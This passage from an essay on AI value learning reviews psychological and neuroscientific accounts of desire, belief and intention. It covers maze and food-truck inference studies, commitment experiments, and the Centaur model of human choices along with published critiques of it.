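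Smith and his co-authors seem right that, for decisions at least, the theory keeps the distinction and changes only the notation. But writing both belief and desire as probabilities adds a risk that a value learner will confuse them. The woman with the videos knows from experience that she will probably still be awake at two, and hopes to be asleep by then. A system that mistook her expectation for her hope would help her to stay up. Someone who has been ill for years may firmly expect to be in pain tomorrow, and the same mistake would lead the system to help cause that pain.

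We can tell the two kinds of number apart in the equations because a modeller has labelled them. In a brain, we would have to infer the labels from how each state behaves, for instance whether it resists change when the evidence goes against it. That test is useful but not conclusive, because delusions are beliefs that also resist evidence.

### Values as feelings about concepts

Sotala proposes a new definition of human values, which goes further than choosing liking over wanting. He thinks the standard notion of preference is inadequate because it treats people as black boxes that turn situations into choices. His example is American property law, which used to hold that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. To predict that people would accept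 the change, a system would have needed to learn why they cared about owning land, not just that they had preferred unlimited ownership.

His definition comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation includes the rewards still to come as well as the immediate one, such as the taste of food:

V(situation) = reward now + γ × V(next situation)

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts what comes later. Sotala suggests that the brain learns concepts that group together situations with similar prospects of reward, and that it records each concept's value partly as a good or bad feeling. On this view, our values are concepts we have come to associate with good or bad feelings strongly enough to care about them for their own sake. He cites a survey in which people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. He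 also cites an artificial agent trained on Atari games, which learned similar internal representations for situations in Space Invaders that looked different but had similar value.

A value learner of this kind would learn what a person finds rewarding, such as food, company or moral approval. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For a new situation, it would simulate how much reward the person would get from living in it. To stop the system from rewiring people to feel good, Sotala would have it apply the same map to its own plans and drop any that the person's present values would reject.

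The proposal gives a system something besides choices to look at, and it can explain why a person's values change. But feelings spread in ways that people regret. Sotala describes someone who is afraid of snakes and turns down invitations to the zoo. In time, the person may become anxious about invitations themselves. The equation reproduces this. If a snake counts as −10 and γ is 0.9, then a visit that is sure to end at the snake house is worth −9, and an invitation that is sure to lead to the visit is worth −8.1. A value learner that took these feelings as the person's values would protect him from invitations, whereas a therapist would encourage him to go to the zoo.

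The check on the system's own plans might help if "overcoming my fear" has a good feeling attached to it. Two feelings then conflict, and the system needs a way to decide between them. Sotala proposes that the system should predict how the person would resolve the conflict by reasoning about it, and notes that the outcome may depend on the order in which the person considers the questions. He also acknowledges that his framework does not fully explain inner conflict, that the brain may have several reinforcement learning systems, and that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

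### Values as words

According to a more speculative hypothesis, human values are found mainly in language. On this view, the brain has a fairly simple system that learns from basic rewards such as food, and a much larger one that learns to model the world by predicting it. People in rich countries rarely go hungry, so basic rewards don't determine most of their choices. They guide those choices with ideas such as fairness or loyalty, which they learn from parents, friends and books much as they learn the rest of their language. They come to attach feelings to these ideas through approval and blame, and use the ideas to plan.

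Unlike a fixed reward function, this would explain why people change their values after a conversation, hold values that contradict each other and often fail to live up to the ones they profess. It is also encouraging for value learning, because a language model trained on human writing would acquire the same ideas from much the same source. Current models discuss fairness and loyalty with considerable skill, but a system that understands an idea may not act on it.

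If the hypothesis is correct, an assistant should presumably pay more attention to what people say they value than to what they crave. It would remind the woman with the videos that she thinks sleep is important. But the feelings people attach to ideas come partly from association. If people repeatedly hear a policy mentioned alongside things they already approve of, some of that approval can pass to the policy without any argument. Propaganda works this way. So a person may profess some values that she would give up if she knew how she acquired them, and a list of her values would not show which ones.

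### What a complete neuroscience would leave open

For the woman with the videos, an assistant could act on her craving, her enjoyment, her expectation of being asleep, her feelings about rest or her stated belief that people should go to bed on time. Neuroscientists might one day measure all of these. Their measurements would be the most detailed form of what Armstrong calls white-box knowledge, but they would still not show which state should take priority. Steiner argues similarly in *The AI is the model* that there is no single true utility function for a human being, and no single true level of abstraction at which to look for one.

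Neuroscience can still correct mistakes that folk psychology makes easy. If a man says he gambles because he enjoys it, but every measure of liking has been falling for years while he bets more and more, he is probably wrong about his own reasons, which would matter to anyone trying to help him. But this finding is a reason to help him stop only if we also judge that a craving without enjoyment deserves less weight, and he may have his own view about that.

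The obvious way to find out is to ask him, which means using the words "want", "enjoy" and "regret" again. His answer could be mistaken or change by morning, so it doesn't settle the matter either. But asking lets him take part in the decision, and a designer can plan for it without waiting for the dispute about eliminativism to end. The assistant's model of him would have separate variables for what he craves, what he enjoys and what he approves of on reflection, instead of a single variable for desire. When these conflict, as they do whenever he places a bet, the assistant would have reason to ask him before it acts.

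## Do people understand one another through beliefs and desires?

An assistant that asks a gambler what he wants still has to interpret his answer. Stich and Steiner both suggest that the standard for interpreting it should come from how people interpret one another. Psychologists can test whether people do this in terms of beliefs and desires. They usually compare people's guesses about a stranger with those produced by computer programs that use different methods.

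### Aliens in a maze

In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall stood between the alien and goals A and B, and a gap in the wall gave a short cut to B. When the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest steps led equally towards both. They seem to have reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

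Baker and colleagues wrote inverse-planning programs that make this kind of inference. The programs assumed that the alien takes a short route to its goal, apart from some random error. One program assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed for a stop on the way. A much simpler program used only the alien's latest step and took the goal to be whatever lay in that direction.

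Two more experiments used similar mazes. In one, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the route and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien reach the same goal several times and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each program's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

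| What the program assumes | Goal so far | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest step matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the latest step was nearly enough, because the alien usually walked towards its goal. It was not enough to predict a new route. When an alien made the same detour from several starting points, people expected it to do so again. The program that allowed for a stop also predicted this, while the programs with changeable goals treated each detour as a change of goal and predicted further changes at random.

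No program did best in all three experiments, so people apparently use different ideas of a goal for different tasks. The study is also weaker evidence about belief than about desire. In every program, the alien is assumed to know the whole maze, so none has to represent the alien's beliefs.

### The missing food truck

The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues added beliefs. In one scene, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, sees a Lebanese truck behind the building and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

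The full program jointly infers what the student sees, believes and wants. Baker and colleagues compared it with two versions that each lacked a part, and with a formula that turned movements directly into ratings. In their second experiment, participants could not see the food carts. They knew that a person liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and had to work out from the person's path where each cart stood.

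| What the program assumes | Desires | Beliefs | Places of the hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees, believes and wants | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the person nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Only movements matter | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs naturally ruins a program's predictions about beliefs, but the second row shows that it also worsens predictions about desires, which is the most telling result. A program that can't represent the student as hoping for a Mexican truck can't explain his walk well. People's ratings of what he wanted seem to depend on what they thought he believed, as we would expect from the closed-café calculation.

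In the second experiment, shown in the last column, participants answered a question about carts, not about anybody's mind. The program with beliefs and desires still matched their answers best. However, the experimenters had told participants what the person liked, which invites them to think in terms of beliefs and desires.

The fit is less impressive in other respects. The movement formula did about as well as the full program on beliefs, although its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The 73 scenarios came in seven basic types, and the full program's success with desires came almost entirely from telling the types apart. Within a type, its predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings of desire. Baker and colleagues also left out five further scenarios because the student's behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent. That is reasonable in a test of how people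 interpret rational behaviour, but a value learner will constantly encounter behaviour that doesn't fit that description, like that of the man with the chocolate allergy.

Baker and colleagues present the program as an account of the problem people solve and leave open which shortcuts people use to solve it, so it doesn't have to describe what happens in their heads. Cushman, in *Computational Social Psychology*, makes the same point about Bayesian models in general, which specify what a thinker with unlimited resources would conclude.

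### Learning from someone with different tastes

People could also learn from others by copying them, without thinking about what those others want. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. They scanned 43 people who were watching other players choose between three slot machines. Each machine paid out the same three foods, but with different probabilities. The participants never saw the payouts. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat what one of their choices produced.

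Before this, the participants had learned the players' tastes. One player liked the same foods as they did, and the other had roughly opposite tastes. Copying works with the first player but fails badly with the second, so Collette and colleagues also let their imitation model reverse the second player's choices. But a model that inferred what each machine probably gave, based on the player's tastes, still explained almost every participant's choices better. The difference was clearest for the middle-ranked machine, where reversing someone's choices gives little guidance.

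The brain scans supported the same conclusion. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, rose with a machine's value to the player, not to the participant, even when the two had opposite tastes. The participants were apparently keeping track of the player's point of view.

The results show that people can use another person's desires to learn about the world, but not how people discover those desires, because the experimenters first taught participants the players' tastes. A value learner usually faces the reverse problem. It may know what is in each machine but have to find out who likes it.

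### Are intentions more than strong desires?

None of these programs includes intention in Bratman's sense, a commitment that resists reconsideration. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for such commitments in a simple computer game. Fifty students steered a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. They knew that random drift would sometimes push the character off course. On the last trial, the drift was planned. As soon as a student's move showed which restaurant they were heading for, the game pushed the character closer to the other one.

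A program that only maximised reward switched restaurants in all 50 simulated runs. Of the 50 students, 35 kept going to the original restaurant, even though it was now further away and they had been told to be efficient. Across all the trials, the longer a student had taken to reveal a choice, the more likely they were to stick to it.

A second experiment put people at a crossroads where one path led to only one of two restaurants and an equally short path kept both within reach. People who had taken four steps before the crossroads chose the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time. In an online version, people chose that path 64% of the time after four steps, but only 34% of the time when they met the crossroads at the very start. People seem to have preferred to keep their options open until they had made up their minds. The preference disappeared when the experimenters moved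 the restaurants so that both paths kept both options open.

As with the man who keeps walking to his usual café, an observer who left out intentions would probably overestimate how much these students liked their chosen restaurant. A model could avoid that mistake without Bratman's theory by including a penalty for changing plans or for thinking again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that intentions save mental effort. Either way, the model must include more than how much a person wants each restaurant.

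There is some evidence that people notice commitments in others as well as acting on their own. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that observers tell an intention from a desire by its content, its role in reasoning and the degree of commitment. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention*, a conference poster by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), reports two experiments in which people expected others with conflicting desires to plan in line with their intentions.

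Commitment also seems to be partly a performance for others. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the restaurant game with people who were alone, playing alongside a computer or a person, or sitting in front of someone reading a book. Every kind of company made them stick to their choices more. People playing alongside another player also avoided the restaurant the other player seemed to be heading for, although the experimenters had told them they didn't need to. A value learner that records people in company will therefore observe more persistence than they show in private, and could wrongly infer that what they want has changed.

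### Knowing before believing

A simpler account of the student and the food trucks is that he hoped for Mexican food and went to look behind the building because he couldn't see what was there. This account includes a desire and a gap in his knowledge, but no false belief. The experimenters asked participants to rate beliefs, so we can't tell from the ratings which account people would have given unprompted.

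*Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) argues that attributing knowledge is a more basic ability than attributing belief. Many philosophers have analysed knowledge as a belief that meets extra conditions, which suggests the opposite order, in which people must understand belief before they can understand knowledge. The paper argues that other primates track what their companions know but not what they believe, that children understand knowledge earlier than belief, and that adults judge what someone knows faster than what someone believes.

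One reason knowledge might be easier to attribute than belief is that people can know only what is true. You can work out what a friend knows by starting with your own picture of the world and marking the parts she has seen. But to work out what she falsely believes, you need a second picture that contradicts yours.

Some of the evidence that adults follow beliefs without effort has also proved unreliable. A well-known 2010 experiment by Kovács, Téglás and Endress seemed to show that adults automatically register what an onlooker believes, even when the belief is irrelevant to their task. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* describes eight studies that reproduced the effect and traced it to the timing of an attention check. This removes one argument that belief comes first, but it does not show that people seldom think about beliefs.

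Other psychologists dispute whether children understand knowledge before belief. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, points to cases in which children seem to grasp belief first. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, answer "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge. Registering that a girl has seen a parcel, for instance, seems less demanding than understanding that she knows about the parcel but doesn't know it is her birthday present. The latter seems about as demanding as understanding a false belief.

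An assistant often needs to track only what a person knows, which is simpler than tracking what they believe. If someone walking to a café doesn't know that it is closed, the assistant already has a reason to tell them. But "doesn't know" describes both someone who is sure the café is open and someone who has never thought about it, and only the first is likely to be walking there for coffee. To infer what the person wants from where they are walking, the assistant also needs to know what they believe. A system that copied human practice might therefore start with what a person has had the chance to learn, and consider false beliefs only when they are needed to explain the person's behaviour.

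### Scripts and roles

The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Ilona Bass argue in *When Other People Feel Like “Robots”* that we often don't think about other people's inner lives at all. Their example is a server in a coffee shop who asks whether you would like milk. You are unlikely to wonder which beliefs and desires led to the question, because the server is following a script. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, a paper based on two studies with 4,528 participants, they argue that recognising automatic behaviour in others is an important and neglected part of how we understand them.

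The server may want to keep the job and believe that this requires asking about milk. That desire and belief would explain why the server follows a script, but not why the script includes that question. A customer who knows the script can predict the next question without any theory about the server. ROTE, an AI system that predicts behaviour by writing it down as short programs, relies on a similar idea.

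Scripts matter even for a value learner that models people with beliefs and desires. A server who asks a customer about milk is following a script, so the question is no evidence that the server cares about milk. A system that treated every action as an expression of what someone wants might wrongly conclude from a thousand orders that servers care a great deal about it. To avoid this, the system has to recognise which actions reveal little about the person who performs them.

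The psychologists Julian Jara-Ettinger and Yarrow Dunham describe a broader approach, the institutional stance, in which an observer predicts what people will do from their roles and the rules that go with them. Passengers expect a bus driver to stop at the next stop whether or not she feels like it, and they would expect the same of her replacement. A football referee may badly want the home team to win and still award a penalty against it. An observer could predict that decision from the rules without knowing about the wish, and would predict wrongly from the wish alone.

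One could turn the rules into desires by supposing that the referee wants even more strongly to be fair. This is sometimes correct, but it is an extra claim, and an observer who has seen only his decisions has little evidence for it. The referee may care about fairness or his fee, or he may never have considered doing anything else. He would give the same penalty today in each case, but the difference would matter to an assistant asked to help him decide whether to retire.

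People also interpret each other through emotions and character. Cushman notes that researchers have extended the methods of the maze studies to how people infer others' feelings, how much others value things and one another, and traits such as trustworthiness, as well as to how people understand sarcasm. When someone steps out into terrible weather and says they love surprise hailstorms, listeners use what they know about what people probably want to conclude that the speaker means the opposite.

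People may mentalize, or think about mental states, less often in daily life than the term "theory of mind" suggests. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that processes not specialised for thinking about minds can often provide a fast substitute. On this account, someone might follow another person's gaze because faces and eyes attract attention, without thinking about what that person sees.

Together these findings suggest that folk psychology is a loose collection of methods, one of which is attributing beliefs and desires. This method is most useful when someone does something unexpected. If a server asked whether you would like gravel in your coffee, you would immediately wonder what the server was thinking. A value learner that modelled people the way they model one another would need roles and routines for ordinary cases and a way to notice when those are not enough. Some philosophers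 argue that attributing beliefs and desires also regulates how people behave.

### Do all cultures describe minds in the same way?

The participants in the maze experiments came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the 50 students in the first restaurant game came from Zhejiang University in China. If people elsewhere think about minds differently, designers who want AI systems to understand people as humans do have to decide which group's way of understanding to copy.

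Bender and Gatewood (2021), in *Knowledge is belief*, argue that culture and language shape the relation between knowledge and belief, and that this affects both theory of mind and teaching. They object to treating the two as entirely separate kinds of mental state with separate evolutionary purposes. Heyes cites a 2011 study by Shahaeian and colleagues which found that two components of mentalizing tend to develop in opposite orders in Iranian and Australian children. The Iranian children tended to understand that someone who has not looked in a box doesn't know what is in it before they understood that two people can have different opinions. The Australian children tended to learn the second first. So even among typical children, there may be no single answer to whether knowledge comes before belief.

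Anthropologists have reported larger differences in how adults talk. In several Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, and may consider it improper to guess aloud. They may still guess privately. For example, someone who refuses to discuss a neighbour's motives may still hide food from him. But the custom affects what a value learner can find out by asking people, or by reading what they write about each other.

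There is evidence that people vary in how they describe minds, when they learn particular ideas about them as children, and which explanations they consider polite, but much less evidence that some people manage without anything like belief or desire. A designer could reasonably start with those categories everywhere, but should not assume that every user distinguishes "know", "think" and "want" as an English speaker does.

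### Inferring one value from another

People also predict what others want in situations that have never arisen, as de Font-Reaulx did with Macron's cousin and the scorpion. De Font-Reaulx thinks a machine could do the same, because people value many things for the sake of other things. His main example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. Inverse reinforcement learning might record only that she finds vaccinations rewarding. This would predict that she will get one, but it would miss the reason and everything else that follows from it.

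He proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is whatever it is worth for its own sake, *r(o)*, plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it does not

This calculation of a person's desires uses their own probabilities, so it depends on their beliefs. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −10 and not having it as 0. She thinks her chance of catching it this winter is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. The impact of the vaccine is then (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5. If she counts a sore arm as −0.3, being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her.

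A pharmacist now offers Miriam a nasal spray, which she has never been offered before. She believes it would reduce her risk to 10% and have no side effects. Its value is (−10 × 0.10) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.0, so the system can predict that she would like the spray but slightly prefer the injection. If she learns that she is already immune, the vaccine's impact falls to zero and only the sore arm remains. A system that had recorded only that vaccination was worth 1.2 would keep booking appointments for her even after she learned this.

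This is an advantage over a list of rewards, and it resembles what people do when they buy a present for someone they know only slightly. It also depends on the system attributing the right beliefs to Miriam. To support the claim that human values have this structure, De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research that explains much of motivation as the calculation of expected value. But a brain that calculates expected values in many tasks could still produce values that don't fit together.

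Suppose Miriam dreads the flu and says that the vaccine works, but doesn't want to be vaccinated. The formula can still account for her choice. Perhaps she is so afraid of needles that the injection counts as −2, or perhaps she doesn't really trust the vaccine. Because every outcome has its own *r*, the system can always explain a choice by adding an intrinsic like or dislike, much as one can always find a reward function to fit a policy. The method makes useful predictions only if the designer assumes that people value relatively few things for their own sake. That assumption seems right for vaccinations but less so for weddings, where guests care about being there as well as about what comes of it.

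In other cases, no set of numbers fits a person's choices. One nurse tells Miriam that 95% of vaccinated people escape the flu, and she accepts the vaccine. Another tells her that 5% of them catch it, and she refuses. Both nurses have described the same outcome, which can have only one value in the formula, and any value will predict one of her answers wrongly. The system could take an average, treat one answer as a mistake, or suppose that she thinks of the two descriptions as different outcomes. De Font-Reaulx defines an outcome's value as how someone would judge it on encountering it, but this doesn't settle which option is right, because Miriam judged the same outcome differently each time.

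He does raise the related problem of a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it does them almost no harm. He leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke or serve what they would want if they knew how harmful it is. The structure of their values helps a little here, because the system can trace the desire to the false belief and tell them the facts. Miriam, however, may have no false belief to correct. If someone points out that the two nurses said the same thing, she will probably settle on one answer, but her choice could depend on which nurse she spoke to last.

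## Do models without beliefs and desires predict people better?

Miriam's two answers are a problem for a system that needs a single number for what she values, but not for one that only forecasts what she will do. A predictive model trained on enough patients could learn how a nurse's wording changes their answers without deciding which answer expresses Miriam's real wishes. Recent predictive models built on a very large scale often forecast people's choices better than psychologists' theories do.

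### Ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the best known of these models. The researchers started from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which button they pressed and what happened next. Centaur was trained to predict only the person's responses. The researchers left Llama's 70 billion parameters (the numbers that determine a network's output) unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total, without reserving any for beliefs or desires.

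To measure the fit, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and looked at the probability that Centaur gave to each choice these people made:

score = −ln P(the choice the person made)

Lower scores are better. A model that gives the actual choice a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. The specialised models that psychologists developed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56, or about 57%. Llama without the extra training on the experiments averaged 0.58, or about 56%, so a general language model predicted choices nearly as well as the specialised models.

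Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Bowers and colleagues (2025), gives the result as 159 of 160. There were fewer separate comparisons than that, because the 14 specialised models cover only most of the experiments, and some experiments use the same task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, count 46 tasks in the benchmark, 38 of which have a published specialised model. Centaur's lead is still very wide.

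However, this lead is not over belief–desire models. The rivals that Binz and colleagues name include a model of how people sort objects into categories, several models of learning from reward, and prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities when they gamble. Some contain something like a desire (a value for each option) or something like a belief (an estimate of how often an option yields a reward). But each does this for only one narrow kind of task, and unlike Baker and colleagues' programs, none of them infers a person's false beliefs from their behaviour.

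The comparison also favoured Centaur because Binz and colleagues fitted each of the other models with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far. If a participant has turned down the riskier gamble forty times in a row, Centaur can predict that she will do so again, but prospect theory with the average person's attitude to risk can't adjust to her. Part of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from adapting to individuals, which a belief–desire model could do too.

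### Spaceships and magic carpets

Psychologists use one of the experiments, the two-step task, to separate habit from planning. A player chooses between two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's usual planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a player takes the first ship, lands on the second ship's usual planet, and finds treasure there. A player acting from habit will take the first ship again because it led to treasure, while a player who plans will switch to the second because it flies to that planet more often.

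The planner's choice is easy to describe using belief and desire, since she wants treasure and believes the second ship is more likely to take her to it. The specialised model for this task has explicit terms for both, combined with a tendency to act from habit. It is probably the closest to a belief–desire model among Centaur's rivals, although it assumes the player's belief about the ships is correct.

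Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version of this task that replaces the spaceships with magic carpets, which do not appear in Psych-101. They also tested it on Maggie's farm, a game in which players choose repeatedly between three options with unknown payoffs, and on questions based on an American law school entrance test. The training data contained similar games with two options and some with more than three, but no studies of logical reasoning. The table gives the average scores, and lower numbers again mean better predictions.

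| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options (Maggie's farm) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For each of the two new games, the specialised model had to use parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data. This worked tolerably for the carpets and very badly for Maggie's farm, which shows that an explicit theory can also fail to transfer. Centaur predicted people's choices well in both games. On logical reasoning, it gave people's actual responses a typical probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama, so the extra training helped. Binz and colleagues had no suitable theory to compare it with, so we don't know how well a good one would have done. They report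 that Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than imitating a whole session, because the model is given the person's actual choices up to that point. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In the two-step task, some simulated players only planned, some acted only from habit and others mixed the two, much as in the human data.

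The third simulation is the closest to everyday mind-reading. In the original study, people watching games similar to rock, paper, scissors could predict the moves of human players but struggled when an equation generated the moves. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up something important about human cognition. It may have, but the result doesn't show whether Centaur learned what players tend to want and expect or just which sequences of moves are common among people.

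### The instruction to press J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on superficial patterns. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and made three altered versions of the text. The first removed the instructions, the second removed everything except the participant's choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

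Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the list of past choices. It did worse in every altered version than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed. But they conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions, since a system that did would have pressed J.

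The test with the letter J is less damaging to Centaur than it sounds. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript shows that the participant kept pressing other buttons after the order, so a sensible observer would soon decide that the participant was ignoring it. The version with choices alone is more informative, because it shows how much one can predict from the habit of repeating or alternating. A forecaster should use such habits because they are real features of human behaviour, but they reveal almost nothing about what the person is trying to achieve.

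Xie and Zhu raised a similar worry in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and Oh and Gobet examined it on a larger scale. Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way and removed information from the text step by step. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained with the altered text. For example, if chance is 0.69 and a model scores 0.49 with the full text and 0.59 with the altered text (lower is better), it has kept half of its advantage.

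When Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, the models kept 84% of their predictive performance on average across 27 experiments. When they also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models fell slightly below chance. With the choices alone, the models did even worse. Losing the content of what participants saw and were told accounted for about three quarters of the total drop in performance. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the text is enough to explain the models' success.

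They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trial was unrelated to the one before. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in that experiment, as it should.

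This is good evidence against the claim that such models use only a crude shortcut. It is weaker evidence about how much they depend on each kind of information, because a network can fail on strange text for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The models scored below chance, which suggests that the vague phrases pushed them toward wrong predictions. The results come from Oh and Gobet's own models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters, and not from Centaur.

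### A memory for 256 digits

Bowers and colleagues looked for differences between Centaur and people. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, Bowers and colleagues could get it to respond in one millisecond. They argue that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human thought, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour.

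These limits matter when helping people. A pharmacist's assistant needs to know that a patient will probably forget a long list of instructions by the time he gets home. An assistant relying on a model that is accurate on ordinary experiments but has no stable limit on memory might expect him to follow all of them, and mistake his forgetting for reluctance. Folk psychology doesn't supply a precise limit either, as the example of the man who forgot his sister's birthday shows. But a designer can add one to an explicit model and know that it will still apply in new situations.

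Another objection is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. Established theories of the mind rule some things out. No serious one allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, for example. If people's memories did work that way, a model trained as Centaur was would learn to predict it just as readily. Centaur's success therefore doesn't explain why people behave as they do rather than in some quite different way.

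Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. In the Go/No-Go experiment, people have to respond quickly to one signal and hold back when they see another. Centaur processes a written description of this task, and nobody has tested whether people given that description would behave the same way. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) goes further, with an imaginary demon who observes that in all 160 experiments Centaur only finishes a story about someone else taking part in an experiment.

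This counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less as a human model for value learning, because a value learner is also an observer trying to predict what someone else will do next. The learner's designer should worry that Centaur can learn only patterns that remain when behavior is transcribed as text. A patient's hesitation before saying "yes, fine" may reveal more about what he wants than the words do, and a transcript of button presses would leave it out.

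Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that Centaur's results are not special. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether an AI system that behaves like people also works like them. They checked Centaur against four features that psychologists' accounts of the two-step task require, such as learning from each reward as it arrives and having a limited working memory. Centaur had only one of the four, in that it could keep information available between the first choice and the outcome.

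Da Pelo and colleagues then gave five general-purpose language models a file about the two-step task and compared their answers with human choices. The best model scored 0.54, against 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). But the file contained the outcome of each option on each trial, including which aliens would hand over treasure, information the human players did not have. When the researchers removed the current trial's outcomes for two of the models, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, where 0.69 is chance. They also had to estimate probabilities by asking for the same answer 150 times, so the comparison with Centaur is rough. The experiment illustrates their main point, that a system can match people's choices by using something people do not have, but it does not show that any good language model can do what Centaur does.

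The same caution applies to brain scans. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people playing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues showed general language models an example pattern of activity for 14 brain regions, then had them write out patterns of their own, which correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. They acknowledge that the models may have been reproducing the example's general shape, and that their figure isn't comparable with Centaur's because the methods differ. A high correlation can therefore be easy to obtain. Even a perfect match would not solve Armstrong's labelling problem.

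Binz's team seems not to have published a formal reply to these critics. Its later work addresses one limitation the team acknowledged in the original paper, the narrow range of people and tasks in the data. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and includes more studies of children and of different cultures. The team also found that the further training companies use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant makes it a worse model of human behavior. This is a reason to keep an assistant's model of people separate from the assistant itself, which might otherwise predict that its user will be as patient and consistent as it is.

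The original paper also contains a partial answer to the complaint about explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to describe the participants' strategy in words, then turned the description into a simple formula. In this formula, people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur still predicted the choices much better, so the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur got right and the formula got wrong. In all of these, people had followed a better expert against the majority. The researchers revised the formula to weigh both considerations, which gave them a model that a person can read and that fits the choices as well as Centaur does.

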